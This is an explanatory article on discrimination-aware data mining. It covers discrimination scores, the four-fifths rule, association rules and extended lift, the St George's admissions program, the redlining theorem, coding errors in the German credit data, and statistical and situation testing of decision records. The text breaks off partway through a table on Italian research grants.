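# Discrimination-aware data mining: how classifiers inherit bias from their features, and the attempts to find and remove it

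## Classifiers, decision records and discrimination law before 2008

Discrimination-aware data mining is a branch of computer science that deals with unlawful discrimination in decisions people or computers make from data, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. One task, called discrimination discovery, is to search past decisions made by people or models for evidence of discrimination. The other, discrimination prevention, is to train a predictive model that does not discriminate even if its training data reflects discrimination. The field dates from 2008, when Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, computer scientists at the University of Pisa, published a method for finding discriminatory rules in decision records. They drew on earlier work in machine learning, law and economics, and were responding to earlier warnings.

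### How a classifier learns from records

Credit scoring is the standard example. A bank keeps a table of past applicants, with one row per person. Most of the columns hold features, such as income, employment and credit history. One column holds the label, which is the outcome the bank wants to predict, say "good" or "bad". A learning algorithm uses this table to produce a model, a rule for predicting the label from the features. In a simple scorecard, each feature value is worth a certain number of points, and the algorithm adjusts the points until the totals separate the good rows from the bad ones as well as possible. A model that sorts people into classes is called a classifier. The bank then uses it to predict labels for new applicants.

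Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, distinguishes the algorithm from the model it produces. Only the model is used in decisions, so only the model can discriminate. The algorithm matters because its designer can include or omit steps that prevent it from producing a discriminatory model.

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of rows on which its output matches the label. If a bank's loan officers used to turn down creditworthy women, and the label column records their decisions, a model that also turns down creditworthy women will score well. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, give an example from hiring. If employers habitually deny certain jobs to pregnant women, the records will contain a strong association between pregnancy and rejection, and a learning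 algorithm will probably learn it and turn the habit into a general rule.

Some labels record what a person later did rather than a decision about them. Ruggieri and colleagues worked with one dataset of each sort. They treated the German credit data, a public file of 1,000 bank customers classed as good or bad credit, as a record of past decisions. The second file, from a 1999 data-mining competition, covers 827 loans and records whether the client had repaid, so they described it as a dataset of "behaviours, not decisions". A repayment label has the advantage of not containing a loan officer's opinion of the applicant, but it exists only for people who got a loan. A bank that has refused nearly everyone from one district therefore has almost no evidence about how those people would have repaid. Statisticians call this gap selection bias.

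### Protected attributes, proxies and redlining

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the law forbids unequal treatment. According to Žliobaitė's summary, European Union directives cover race and ethnic origin, disability, age, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender and nationality. US federal statutes on credit, housing and employment also cover marital status and pregnancy. Data miners generally leave it to legislators to decide which attributes are protected.

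Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected attribute, as when a landlord refuses to let to a tenant from an ethnic minority. Indirect discrimination, which need not be intentional, means applying a neutral-looking rule that burdens a protected group disproportionately without justification. Žliobaitė's example is a club that admits only people who can show a driving licence, which excludes people whose eyesight bars them from holding one. The nearest terms in US law are "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact".

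Mortgage redlining is the most common example in the data-mining literature. US banks drew lines around neighbourhoods they considered high risk, many of them minority neighbourhoods, and refused home loans there. The banks' rule did not mention race, but by using addresses it excluded many of the people that a rule based on race would have excluded. The address was a proxy, meaning a feature that is not itself protected but is correlated with a protected attribute.

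The simplest check for discrimination, which Žliobaitė calls the twin test, misses redlining. It compares two imagined people who differ only in the protected attribute to see whether they get the same decision. A black and a white applicant from the same redlined street do, since the bank refuses both. The harm shows up only in a comparison of whole groups, because a larger share of black applicants live in the redlined area. Žliobaitė therefore adds a second requirement, that predictions may differ between groups only as far as non-protected characteristics justify, but concedes that it is very hard to work out how large a difference they justify. A bank will say that it avoided the neighbourhood because of the risk, which may sometimes be true.

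### The discrimination score and the four-fifths rule

Comparing groups takes a number. The most common one in this literature is the discrimination score: the favoured group's rate of positive decisions minus the disadvantaged group's rate. (Žliobaitė lists it as the "mean difference".) Take a bank with 200 applicants:

- Men: 60 of 100 get the loan, a rate of 0.60.
- Women: 45 of 100 get the loan, a rate of 0.45.

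The score is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. A score of zero means equal rates, and a negative score means the supposedly disadvantaged group did better. The score doesn't show what caused the gap. If the women in this example had asked for much larger loans, some or all of the 0.15 might be justified.

In 1978 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies instead adopted a ratio, the four-fifths rule, in their *Uniform guidelines on employee selection procedures*. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 1978). A procedure with adverse impact is presumed discriminatory unless the employer can validate it, for example by showing that test scores correlate with job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid,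 the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

If the bank's 200 applicants had been job candidates, the ratio would be 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, below the threshold. If the rates were instead 0.90 for men and 0.75 for women, the discrimination score would still be 0.15, but the ratio would rise to 0.83 and the employer would pass. The choice of measure can decide which employer looks worse, since comparing rejection rates reverses the result: women's rejection rate is 1.4 times men's in the first case (0.55 against 0.40) and 2.5 times in the second (0.25 against 0.10).

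The regulators meant four-fifths as a rough threshold. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it depends on only a few people. With ten candidates in each group, hiring six men and four women gives a ratio of 0.67, and hiring one more woman raises it to 0.83. The rule was always an enforcement guide for employment, not a general definition of discrimination, and its future in that role is uncertain. According to the Office of Personnel Management (2026), which runs US federal hiring policy, a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 found the guidelines unlawful.

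### Prejudice and calculation

From the 1950s, economists developed two main explanations for discrimination. One is taste-based discrimination, the subject of Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), which comes from dislike of a group. It costs the person who practises it. An employer who turns away good black workers leaves them to competitors, and Becker's work implies that this is unprofitable in a sufficiently competitive market.

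Statistical discrimination can occur without any dislike of a group. A decision maker who cannot tell how a particular applicant will turn out relies on the average of the applicant's group. Suppose that 95 of every 100 borrowers in one group repay and 90 of every 100 in another, and that the lender breaks even if 92 repay. A lender who knows nothing else will refuse the whole second group, including the 90 in every 100 who would have repaid. Ruggieri and colleagues note that this approach is illegal, but they cite field experiments in which it can be profitable, so competition does not protect applicants against it.

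Discrimination from dislike enters a classifier through labels that record decisions. Statistical discrimination can enter even when every label is a true record of behaviour, because a learning algorithm uses whatever helps it to predict, including group averages. In the file of 827 loans, Ruggieri and colleagues found that among clients in high-crime districts who had no credit card and a loan of 30 to 42 months, those over about 56 had trouble repaying 6.17 times as often as the average for such clients. No one had made an unfair decision in that data, but a bank that turned the pattern into a lending rule would be refusing older people because other older people had trouble repaying. It would also have very little evidence for the rule, since the pattern rests on about 0.3% of the file, or two or three clients.

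### Association rules

A single score for a whole bank can hide how smaller groups are treated. For example, women as a group may do as well as men while older women who want car loans are nearly always refused. Looking for such groups means examining combinations of features, and there are far too many to try by hand. Association rules, a standard data mining tool, make the search practical.

Ten invented loan applications are enough to show how they work.

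| Applicant | Neighbourhood | Ethnic group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | South | minority | refused |
| 2 | South | minority | refused |
| 3 | South | minority | refused |
| 4 | South | minority | granted |
| 5 | South | majority | refused |
| 6 | North | minority | refused |
| 7 | North | majority | granted |
| 8 | North | majority | granted |
| 9 | North | majority | granted |
| 10 | North | majority | granted |

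An item is one attribute with one value, such as neighbourhood = South. An itemset is any set of items, such as {South, refused}. The support of an itemset is the share of all records that contain it. Five of the ten applicants live in the South, so supp(South) = 0.5. Four of the ten live in the South and were refused, so supp(South, refused) = 0.4.

An association rule X → Y links two itemsets. Its confidence is the share of the records containing X that also contain Y:

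conf(South → refused) = supp(South, refused) / supp(South) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Eighty per cent of applicants from the South were refused. That figure means little until one knows how often the bank refuses people in general. Lift makes the comparison by dividing the confidence by the support of Y. Half of all the applicants were refused, so

lift(South → refused) = 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6.

Refusal is 1.6 times as common in the South as in the whole file, which is a lift of 1.6. A lift of 1 would mean that neighbourhood and refusal were unrelated. Lift equals supp(X, Y) / (supp(X) × supp(Y)), which is the same if X and Y are swapped, so it cannot show which of the two led to the other.

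The rule minority → refused also has a confidence of 0.8 and a lift of 1.6, as does South → minority. Deleting the ethnic-group column leaves the rule linking the South to refusals in place, and it still applies to largely the same people. But an analyst would then need outside information about who lives in the South to tell whether the rule amounts to redlining.

A rule with high confidence can also be worthless if it covers too few cases. The rule {South, majority} → refused has a confidence of 1 but describes only one applicant. Analysts therefore set a minimum support and ignore rarer rules, which keeps the search manageable but overlooks small groups. An association rule with the label only on the right-hand side, such as South → refused, is a classification rule and can serve as a small classifier.

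### St George's and the data-mining tutorials

Before data miners took up the subject, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had already shown how a computer program could reproduce discrimination by staff. Geoffrey Franglen, who worked at the school, began writing a program in the 1970s to do the first sift of applicants. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), he wanted to save work and remove inconsistencies between selectors. He based the program on an analysis of how staff made their choices, and modified it until by 1979 its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 it was doing all of the initial selection.

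Franglen built the program by hand, so it was not machine learning in the present sense, but he used the same procedure of fitting a rule to past decisions and judging it by how well it reproduced them. The selectors had favoured white men, so the program did too. The national application form did not ask about race, but this protected nobody, because the program inferred race from the applicant's surname and place of birth. The result was closer to direct discrimination than to redlining, because race and sex themselves went into the score.

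Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, found this out by chance in late 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls passing an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier asked Evans to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19, good enough for an interview. Entered as female and non-Caucasian, the same applicant scored 37, which meant rejection. This was the twin test run on a working system. It took about a minute, and any of the staff could have done it years earlier. Evans had raised the problem internally in 1984, but a manager had told him to keep it confidential. A senior committee had reviewed the program before its formal adoption and found nothing wrong.

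Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program had introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system. That is a fair account of where the bias came from, but it understates the effect of automation. Human selectors are inconsistent, so an applicant might get a more favorable reader, but once the program did all the sifting, it applied the same biases to every application.

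St George's also had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this worrying, and pointed out that such percentages mean little without knowing the make-up of the applicants. Nobody had recorded that, so no one could have calculated a discrimination score for any of the schools. The Commission therefore recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form. Žliobaitė similarly argues that an algorithm trained without access to the protected attribute cannot control for discrimination and can produce a fair model only by luck.

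The case had little effect on computer science at first. Data miners came to the problem through privacy. In 2002 Chris Clifton of Purdue University gave a conference tutorial on mining data without exposing anyone's personal records. Most of the slides for Clifton (2002), *Privacy, Security, and Data Mining*, deal with ways of disguising, summarising or separating the data. One slide covers cases where the records stay secret but the result itself is the problem. It gives mortgage redlining as an example, followed by the question "What about data mining that 'singles out' minorities?" Clifton offered no technique, and suggested that project teams rely on experts who know the rules of their own field. Ruggieri and colleagues credit him with recognising, in a slide from his 2003 tutorial, the danger of classifiers that discriminate by race in home loans. Hiding people's identities does not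 prevent this, since a bank can refuse loans to a whole neighbourhood without knowing any resident's name.

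## 2008: finding discriminatory rules in decision records

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination aware data mining*, used association rules to search for discrimination. Their method examines all the rules in a file of decisions and picks out those that burden a protected group. They also considered files with no protected attribute, and concluded that deleting the attribute is "not enough when other background knowledge is available". Someone who knows who lives in a neighbourhood can infer a rule about its residents from a rule about the neighbourhood.

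Ruggieri and colleagues published the full version in 2010. It added a second theorem for attributes with only two values, an analysis of the 827 loans from the 1999 competition, and a longer set of experiments on the German credit data. Those experiments call for some caution because several labels in the German file, including the one for sex, turned out in 2019 to be wrong. The examples below use the labels as they stood in 2010, and the corrections come at the end.

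### Extended lift

The analyst begins by listing the groups that might suffer discrimination. Each can be defined by a single item, such as sex = female, or a combination, such as minority residents of one district. Ruggieri and colleagues call the itemsets on this list potentially discriminatory and all others potentially non-discriminatory. Both labels include "potentially" because a rule about women may have an innocent explanation, and a rule that mentions only a postcode may still be redlining.

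A potentially discriminatory rule has the form A, B → C, where A is the protected group, B is the context (any other conditions) and C is the outcome. In the rule "women who ask for a car loan → refused", A is women and B is asking for a car loan. Dropping A leaves the base rule B → C, which covers everyone in the context. The extended lift compares the two:

extended lift = conf(A, B → C) / conf(B → C).

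If a bank refuses 30% of all car loan applicants but 60% of the women among them, the extended lift is 2.

Extended lift depends heavily on the context, as the ten invented loan applications above show. With no context, it is the same as ordinary lift, which for minority applicants is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. In the North, the bank refused one applicant out of five, and that applicant was the only one from the minority. The extended lift there is 1 / 0.2 = 5, but it is based on one person. In the South, the bank refused three of the four minority applicants and four of all five applicants, so the extended lift is 0.75 / 0.8 = 0.94. By this measure, minority applicants in the South did slightly better than average, but only because the bank refused nearly everybody there. Using a proxy such as region as the context hides redlining, much as the twin test does.

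The analyst also chooses a threshold, α. A rule is α-protective if its extended lift is below α, and α-discriminatory otherwise. Ruggieri and colleagues describe α as the boundary between lawful and unlawful discrimination, but they did not take a value for it from any statute. Their examples use α = 3.

Extended lift can also be written in terms of representation:

extended lift = conf(B, C → A) / conf(B → A).

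This is the group's share of the people refused, divided by its share of everyone in the context. In the earlier example of a bank that refused 55 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, women were 57.9% of the people refused and 50% of the applicants, which gives 1.16. This form connects the measure to the legal idea of over-representation.

A fixed threshold for extended lift is much more lenient towards discrimination against large groups than against small ones. This is because the measure compares a group with all applicants, including the group itself, rather than with everyone else. A group's share of the refusals cannot exceed 100%, so its extended lift cannot exceed 1 divided by its share of the context. If half the applicants are women, and the bank refuses every woman and no man, the extended lift is only 2, and the bank would pass with α set at 3.

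### Strong α-protection

When an outcome has only two values, the measured discrimination can depend on which value the analyst examines. In one context in the German credit file, 11 of the 13 women who were not single (84.6%) had good credit, compared with 96.3% of everyone in the context. The extended lift for "good" is 0.88, which looks harmless. For "bad", the rates are 15.4% and 3.7%, and the extended lift is 4.15.

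Ruggieri and colleagues therefore defined a stricter test. If the full rule has confidence γ and the base rule has confidence δ, the extended lift is γ/δ for the rule's outcome and (1 − γ) / (1 − δ) for the opposite outcome. A rule is strongly α-protective only if both values are below α.

This removes the temptation to report whichever outcome looks better. But where nearly everyone does well, a few bad outcomes produce a large ratio, as with the 4.15, which comes from two women.

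### The redlining theorem

All of this assumes that the file records the protected attribute. If it doesn't, an analyst who finds the rule "applicants from this neighbourhood → refused" needs outside information to know whom it affects, as with the South in the ten invented applications. The theorem shows how to use that information. Let D be the proxy, here the neighbourhood. The bank's own records give two rates:

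- γ = conf(D, B → C), the share of applicants from the neighbourhood whom the bank refused
- δ = conf(B → C), the share of all applicants in the context whom it refused

Two more figures have to come from outside, for instance from a census, a survey or an expert:

- β2 = conf(D, B → A), the share of applicants from the neighbourhood who belong to the protected group
- β1 = conf(A, B → D), the share of the group's applicants who live in the neighbourhood

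The theorem then gives a minimum for the group's refusal rate:

conf(A, B → C) ≥ (β1/β2)(β2 + γ − 1).

The proof is by counting. Suppose 100 people from the neighbourhood applied, 80 of them belong to the group, and the bank refused 95. Even if all five people who got loans belonged to the group, the bank must have refused the other 75 group members. In general, if a share β2 of the applicants from the neighbourhood belongs to the group and the bank refused a share γ of all the applicants from there, then at least β2 + γ − 1 of those applicants are group members who were refused.

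The analyst needs to convert that minimum from a share of the neighbourhood's applicants to a share of the group's. The number of group members in the neighbourhood equals both β2 times the neighbourhood's applicants and β1 times the group's applicants, so the neighbourhood has β1/β2 times as many applicants as the group. Multiplying the minimum by β1/β2 therefore gives the share of the group. The result is still a minimum, because the theorem leaves out any refusals of group members who live elsewhere, which would raise the true rate.

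Dividing the result by δ gives a minimum for the extended lift. If β2 + γ is 1 or less, the two sets of people may not overlap, and the theorem gives no useful minimum. The minimum is still valid if the outside figures for β1 and β2 are underestimates. A similar argument gives a maximum, 1 − (β1/β2)(β2 − γ), which the analyst needs when C is a benefit rather than a refusal.

### Two worked examples

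Ruggieri and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two examples in which the outcome is a bad credit class. The first involves a bank in New York City, and its context is the whole city. The second uses the German credit file, and its context is a group of customers with similar finances.

| | New York | German credit |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | black residents of ZIP code 10451 | women who are not single |
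| Proxy D | living in 10451 | aged 30 or under |
| γ: bad rate among people with the proxy | 0.95 | 0.167 |
| δ: bad rate in the whole context | 0.25 | 0.027 |
| β2: share of people with the proxy who are in the group | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| β1: share of the group who have the proxy | 1 | 0.70 |
| Lowest possible bad rate for the group | 0.9375 | 0.086 |
| Lowest possible extended lift | 3.75 | 3.19 |

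For New York, the calculation is (1/0.8)(0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.9375, and dividing by 0.25 gives 3.75. Black residents of 10451 get a bad rating at least 3.75 times as often as New Yorkers in general, although the bank's records don't include race.

That doesn't mean the bank treated black residents worse than their neighbours. The same calculation for the other 20% of residents gives (1/0.2)(0.2 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.75, which is at least three times the city average. Anyone living in 10451 was likely to get a bad rating. The rule looks like redlining because four out of five of the people it affects are black, though the bank could still argue that the risk justified it.

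β1 equals 1 here only because the group consists of black people who already live in 10451. For black New Yorkers as a whole, β1 would be the share of them who live there. If that were 10%, the minimum bad rate would fall to (0.1/0.8)(0.75) = 0.094, well below the city average of 0.25. A bank can treat one neighbourhood very harshly without much effect on a group that mostly lives elsewhere.

The 80% figure comes from the census, which describes residents, while the theorem is about the people in the bank's file. The difference hardly matters in New York because the bank gave nearly every applicant from 10451 a bad rating. If only 60% of those applicants were black, the minimum extended lift would still be 3.67.

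It matters a great deal in the German example. Only 16.7% of the young customers were bad risks, so the theorem guarantees that some bad risks belong to the group only if more than 83.3% of the young customers do. A figure of 95% exceeds that threshold, but Ruggieri and colleagues calculated that if the analyst can vouch for only 90%, the minimum extended lift drops from 3.19 to 1.93. Lowering β1 by 5% reduces it only to 3.03.

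The German file recorded sex and marital status together in one column, so they could check the answer. The actual extended lift was 3.37, close to the guaranteed minimum of 3.19. If they had treated the young customers and the non-single women as the same people, they would have got 0.167 / 0.027 = 6.19, nearly twice the true figure. Including β1 prevents this mistake. If 99% of the non-single women had been over 30, a rule about young people could have applied to only the remaining 1%, however many of the young customers were women.

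### Inferring one group's rate from another's

The redlining theorem does not help when the only known rule is about men and the question is about women, because nobody in the file is both and β2 is therefore zero. The second theorem, new in 2010, handles this case by using the fact that an overall rate is an average of the rates for each group.

Let γ now be the rate for men in some context, δ the rate for everyone in it, and β the share who are women. Then δ = β × (women's rate) + (1 − β) × γ, so the women's rate is (δ − (1 − β)γ) / β. If the analyst knows β exactly, this formula gives the exact rate, not just a minimum.

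In the paper's example, half the people in one small context were foreign workers. Overall, 90% of people in that context had good credit, including all the national workers, so the rate for foreign workers must be (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. This means 20% of foreign workers were bad risks, compared with an average of 10%, which gives an extended lift of 2.

If the analyst knows only that foreign workers make up between 49.5% and 50.5% of the context, the theorem guarantees 1.62. This bound is lower than necessary because its formula uses the low estimate of β in one place and the high estimate in another, though β can only have one value. Using 50.5% throughout the averaging equation gives 1.98.

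The theorem is more useful to an auditor who can see a bank's rules but not its records than to someone who has the records. Anyone with records marked "not a foreign worker" can already see who the foreign workers are.

### More rules than people

To search the German credit file, Ruggieri and colleagues put four items on their list: women who were not single, people over about 52, foreign workers, and people who were unemployed or were unskilled and non-resident. A standard algorithm then found every itemset above a minimum support. Each itemset that contained an outcome became a rule. For each potentially discriminatory rule, the program looked up the base rule and divided the first rule's confidence by the base rule's.

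With minimum support at 1%, or ten people, the 1,000 records produced 1.45 million potentially discriminatory rules and 1.27 million potentially non-discriminatory ones. Extracting and checking them took under a minute on an ordinary PC of the time. At 0.3%, or three people, there were 20 million potentially discriminatory rules, and the job took about eleven minutes. The computation worked well, but even the 1% threshold produced 1,450 potentially discriminatory rules per person.

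These four rules show what the search found. The outcome in each is bad credit, and the fourth column gives the number of people who fit the whole rule, including the outcome.

| Group | Context | Bad rate in the group | People | Extended lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-single women | 1–4 years in current job, skilled, owning real estate | 48% | 11 | 2.39 |
| Over 52 | 1–4 years in current job, two existing loans | 100% | 5 | 3.60 |
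| Non-single women over 52 | buying a used car | 100% | 3 | 6.06 |
| Over 52 | 1–4 years in current job, savings of 1,000 marks or more | 100% | 2 | 9 |

The most striking rules are based on the fewest people. The context of the last rule contained 18 customers. The two who were bad risks were both over 52. If one of the younger customers had also been a bad risk, the extended lift would have been 6 instead of 9. A search through millions of small contexts is bound to find some large ratios by chance, and extended lift does not correct for this. The Pisa group addressed statistical significance in a separate paper in 2009.

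They also tested how much they could recover with the redlining theorem if the protected items were missing. They used ideal background knowledge, taken from the columns they were treating as missing. At 0.3% support, they could infer 390 rules with an extended lift of at least 4, using whichever outcome gave the larger figure. When background rules were limited to three conditions, the highest extended lift was 2.45, reached by two rules.

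That is a serious limit in practice. The theorem is sound, but its results can only be as specific as the outside data. A census table might give the ethnic make-up of a district, but it is unlikely to give that of its residents who rent, have worked for two years and want to buy a car. At 1% support, the experiment used 2.1 million background rules, whereas Ruggieri and colleagues expected a real analyst to have only thousands.

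### Small towns and older borrowers

In the 1999 competition file, whose label records repayment, the authors also found a way that a bank could unintentionally practice statistical discrimination through a proxy.

One context consisted of clients with loans of 30 to 42 months who lived in districts with high crime and high unemployment. Of these clients, 94% had no trouble repaying, compared with 75% of those whose district had only one or two cities. A bank might well decide to avoid districts with so few cities. That would in effect have been a rule about age, because every client in the context who lived in such a district was over 56, and 80% of the clients over 56 lived in one.

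Ruggieri and colleagues put the burden on older people at 4.2 times the average, which is 25% divided by 6%. This appears to be a slip, because it leaves out β1. With β2 = 1 and β1 = 0.8, their theorem guarantees that at least 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of the older clients had trouble repaying, or 3.3 times the average. The true figure would be 4.2 only if older clients in other districts had trouble repaying just as often.

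The pattern also involves few people. At a minimum support of 1%, which is nine people in this file, the theorem recovered no rule with an extended lift of 1.05 or more.

### The wrong labels in the German credit file

In 2019 Ulrike Grömping of Beuth University of Applied Sciences in Berlin published *South German Credit Data*, a report correcting the file that many researchers had used. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which also hosts the original, published a corrected version as *South German Credit* (2019). According to its notes, the old coding had "severe errors".

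The worst of these for research on discrimination is in the column for sex and marital status. A copy of the old code table at WU Vienna lists one value in that column as "female : divorced/separated/married". Ruggieri and colleagues used this item for women who were not single. But in the original data, single men have the same code, so according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, sex cannot be recovered from the column.

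Universität Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen* reproduces a German table with separate percentages for non-single women and single men. These come to 106 women and 204 men, though they don't show which records belong to which group. About two thirds of the "women" in the 2008 and 2010 papers were therefore men. The 92 single women in the file were also mislabelled as men, because they have a code that the old table gave to married and widowed men.

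The same percentages show what this does to a simple comparison of men and women. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, a paper from 2022 that relied on the old coding, counted 310 women and 690 men, with 109 and 191 of them in default. That is 35.2% of the women and 27.7% of the men, a discrimination score of 0.075. In the German table there are 198 women, of whom 59 did not repay properly, and 802 men, of whom 241 did not. The rates are 29.8% and 30.0%. The gap between the sexes, which made the file attractive for testing methods of removing discrimination, seems to have been a gap between marital groups, produced by a coding mistake. (The table lists no category for widows, so these figures may be slightly off.)

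The column for foreign workers had its two values swapped. The old labels marked nearly all the borrowers as foreign, but the table in Universität Hamburg's document gives only 37 foreign workers in the file. Of these, 33 (89%) repaid, compared with 69% of everyone else. So the example for the second theorem describes the reverse of what happened. In that context, all the foreign workers repaid, and the Germans did worse than average.

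Several contexts are also wrong. The people with "no checking account" had at least 200 marks in their account, or had received their salary there for at least a year. Those with "no known savings" had 1,000 marks or more, while those with "1,000 marks or more" had at least 500 but less than 1,000. The "used car" buyers, 16.5% of whom were bad risks, match the 103 new-car buyers in the German table, 17 of whom did not repay.

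These corrections help explain a puzzle in the worked example with the 3.19. Only 2.7% of the people in its context were bad risks, although they supposedly had a critical credit history, hardly any savings and no checking account. They actually had healthy accounts, and the "critical" credit histories are probably another mislabelling. The strong link in that example between being young and being a non-single woman may also arise simply because unmarried men are often young.

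A more basic problem, which even perfect labels would not have solved, is that the file contains no refusals. Ruggieri and colleagues treated "good" and "bad" as a bank's decisions about applicants, but the UCI Machine Learning Repository defines them by whether the customer kept to the credit contract. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, a 2022 survey, points out that everyone in the file had been granted a loan, between 1973 and 1975. The file therefore could not show whether the bank refused women or foreigners unfairly. At most, it could reveal patterns that might lead a lender to statistical discrimination, as the 1999 file does. Whoever drew the sample also included a far higher proportion of bad loans than the bank had, so the extended lifts cannot be applied to its customers in general.

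The redlining theorem still holds, because its proof only counts how sets of people overlap and assumes nothing about who they are. The arithmetic in the check against the data is also correct, since 3.37 is the extended lift for people with that code and is above the guaranteed 3.19. The rule counts, the running times and the figures for the two rules about everyone over 52 are unaffected, the last because age is stored as a number. The contexts of those two rules do need the corrected labels, which are two or three loans in one and savings of 500 to just under 1,000 marks in the other. Both rules describe repayment rather than treatment by the bank, and both are based on very few people. The examples about women and foreign workers cannot be used as evidence about either group.

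The correction was slow to reach the researchers who use the file. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, German credit was one of the three most used datasets in algorithmic fairness research, probably in part because the 2008 paper had used it. That paper warns that any experiment claiming to extract sex from the file is "noisy at best". *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) had split the combined column into marital status and sex, and treated sex as the protected attribute. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) still listed gender among the file's attributes and said the file was popular as a "reliable benchmark" for methods of reducing bias.

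## 2009–2026: testing whether a pattern is discrimination

The search of the German credit file produced as many as 20 million rules about protected groups from the records of 1,000 customers. Any one of these rules could be a coincidence or have a lawful explanation, such as the group having lower incomes than other applicants. From 2009 the Pisa group developed tests for both possibilities, and later researchers tried to establish whether belonging to the group had caused the bad outcome.

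### Coincidence

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009), in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, put the figures behind each rule into a table with two rows and two columns, then applied standard statistical methods for comparing proportions. One of the most striking rules in the German file concerned three car buyers over 52, all of them bad risks. (The coding errors leave their sex uncertain, but the count stands.) Its table looks like this:

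| | Bad risk | Good risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Other car buyers in the context | 14 | 86 | 100 |

Call the group's bad rate p1 (here 1) and everyone else's p2 (here 0.14). Several measures follow:

- The risk difference, p1 − p2, is 0.86. This is the discrimination score, worked out from bad outcomes instead of good ones.
- The risk ratio, p1 / p2, is 7.1. The extended lift was only 6.06 because its comparison includes the group itself.
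- The relative chance, (1 − p1) / (1 − p2), compares good outcomes and is 0.

A confidence interval shows how reliable such figures are. With three bad risks out of three, the exact 95% interval for the group's underlying rate runs from 29% to 100%. A rate of 29% would be less than twice the average. With 30 out of 30, the interval would start at 88%.

Even so, the rule would pass an ordinary significance test. Of the 103 buyers, 17 were bad risks, so the chance that three buyers picked at random would all be bad is 17/103 × 16/102 × 15/101, or about 1 in 260. That would be fairly good evidence if the analyst had chosen this group in advance, but the analyst found it by checking 20 million rules. Even if no group in the file really differed from any other, one would expect up to 77,000 rules to look at least this unusual, and up to a million to pass the usual 5% threshold.

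The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 million tests, 5% becomes 0.00000025%. No group of three among these buyers could meet that threshold; it would take ten people, all bad risks. The correction is stricter than necessary because many of the rules describe nearly the same people, but without some correction, a long list of significant rules means very little.

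Small groups remain a problem in audits of current models. Cozzi, Perotti and colleagues (2025) call the usual practice of comparing a single estimate with a fixed threshold "statistically brittle", because it ignores sampling error and treats small groups like large ones. Combining attributes, such as sex and ethnicity, makes the groups even smaller.

An analyst who can investigate only the top of the list also has to decide how to rank it. *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2012) compared the top 1,000 rules from the German file under different measures. The measures always gave the same answer on whether a group did worse than others, but often differed on where it did worst. The lists that overlapped least were those ranked by the risk ratio, which the paper associates with the EU Court of Justice, and by the relative chance, which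 US courts use. One rule with a risk ratio of 7.8 was missing from the top 1,000 by relative chance, although a risk ratio of 2.1 was enough to make the top 1,000 by risk ratio.

### Comparing people with their neighbours

Significance testing cannot rule out a lawful explanation. If a bank refuses women more often than men because the women ask for larger loans, more data will only make the gap more statistically significant.

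Lawyers and campaigners test for discrimination with a method called situation testing. They send out pairs of testers, say a man and a woman with equally good qualifications, to apply for the same job or flat. If the woman does worse, that is prima facie evidence of discrimination, meaning it is enough to prove the case unless the other side rebuts it.

In 2011 Binh Thanh Luong, Ruggieri and Turini adapted the method to past records. For each woman with a bad outcome, their program finds the k women and k men in the records who most resemble her, then subtracts the men's refusal rate from the women's. If k is 4 and the bank refused three of the women but one of the men, the difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the difference reaches a chosen threshold, the program labels the woman as discriminated against.

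The result depends on how similarity is measured. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) defines the distance between two people as the average of their differences on every feature except the protected attribute. For a number, such as income, the difference is the gap between the two people divided by the range in the dataset. For a category, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Suppose two applicants both want car loans, have incomes 6,000 apart in a dataset where incomes span 60,000, and live in different regions. Their distance is (0 + 0.1 + 1) / 3 = 0.37. Living in different regions therefore counts as much as the gap between the lowest and highest incomes in the dataset.

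The analyst should match only on features that may lawfully affect the decision. Matching on a proxy, such as district, would hide redlining, as the twin test does.

### Women and Italian research grants

Romei, Ruggieri and Turini, in *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation*, applied the method to real decisions on 3,790 proposals for a 2008 Italian research fund for young scientists. The fund had two programmes, one for untenured researchers aged up to 33 and one for tenured researchers aged up to 39. Reviewers marked each proposal on four criteria, and only proposals with full marks on all four went on to an interview.

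| Programme | Men who passed review | Women who passed review | Relative chance | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untenured | 43 of 881 (4.9%) | 31 of 923 (3.4%) | 0.69 | 1.02 |
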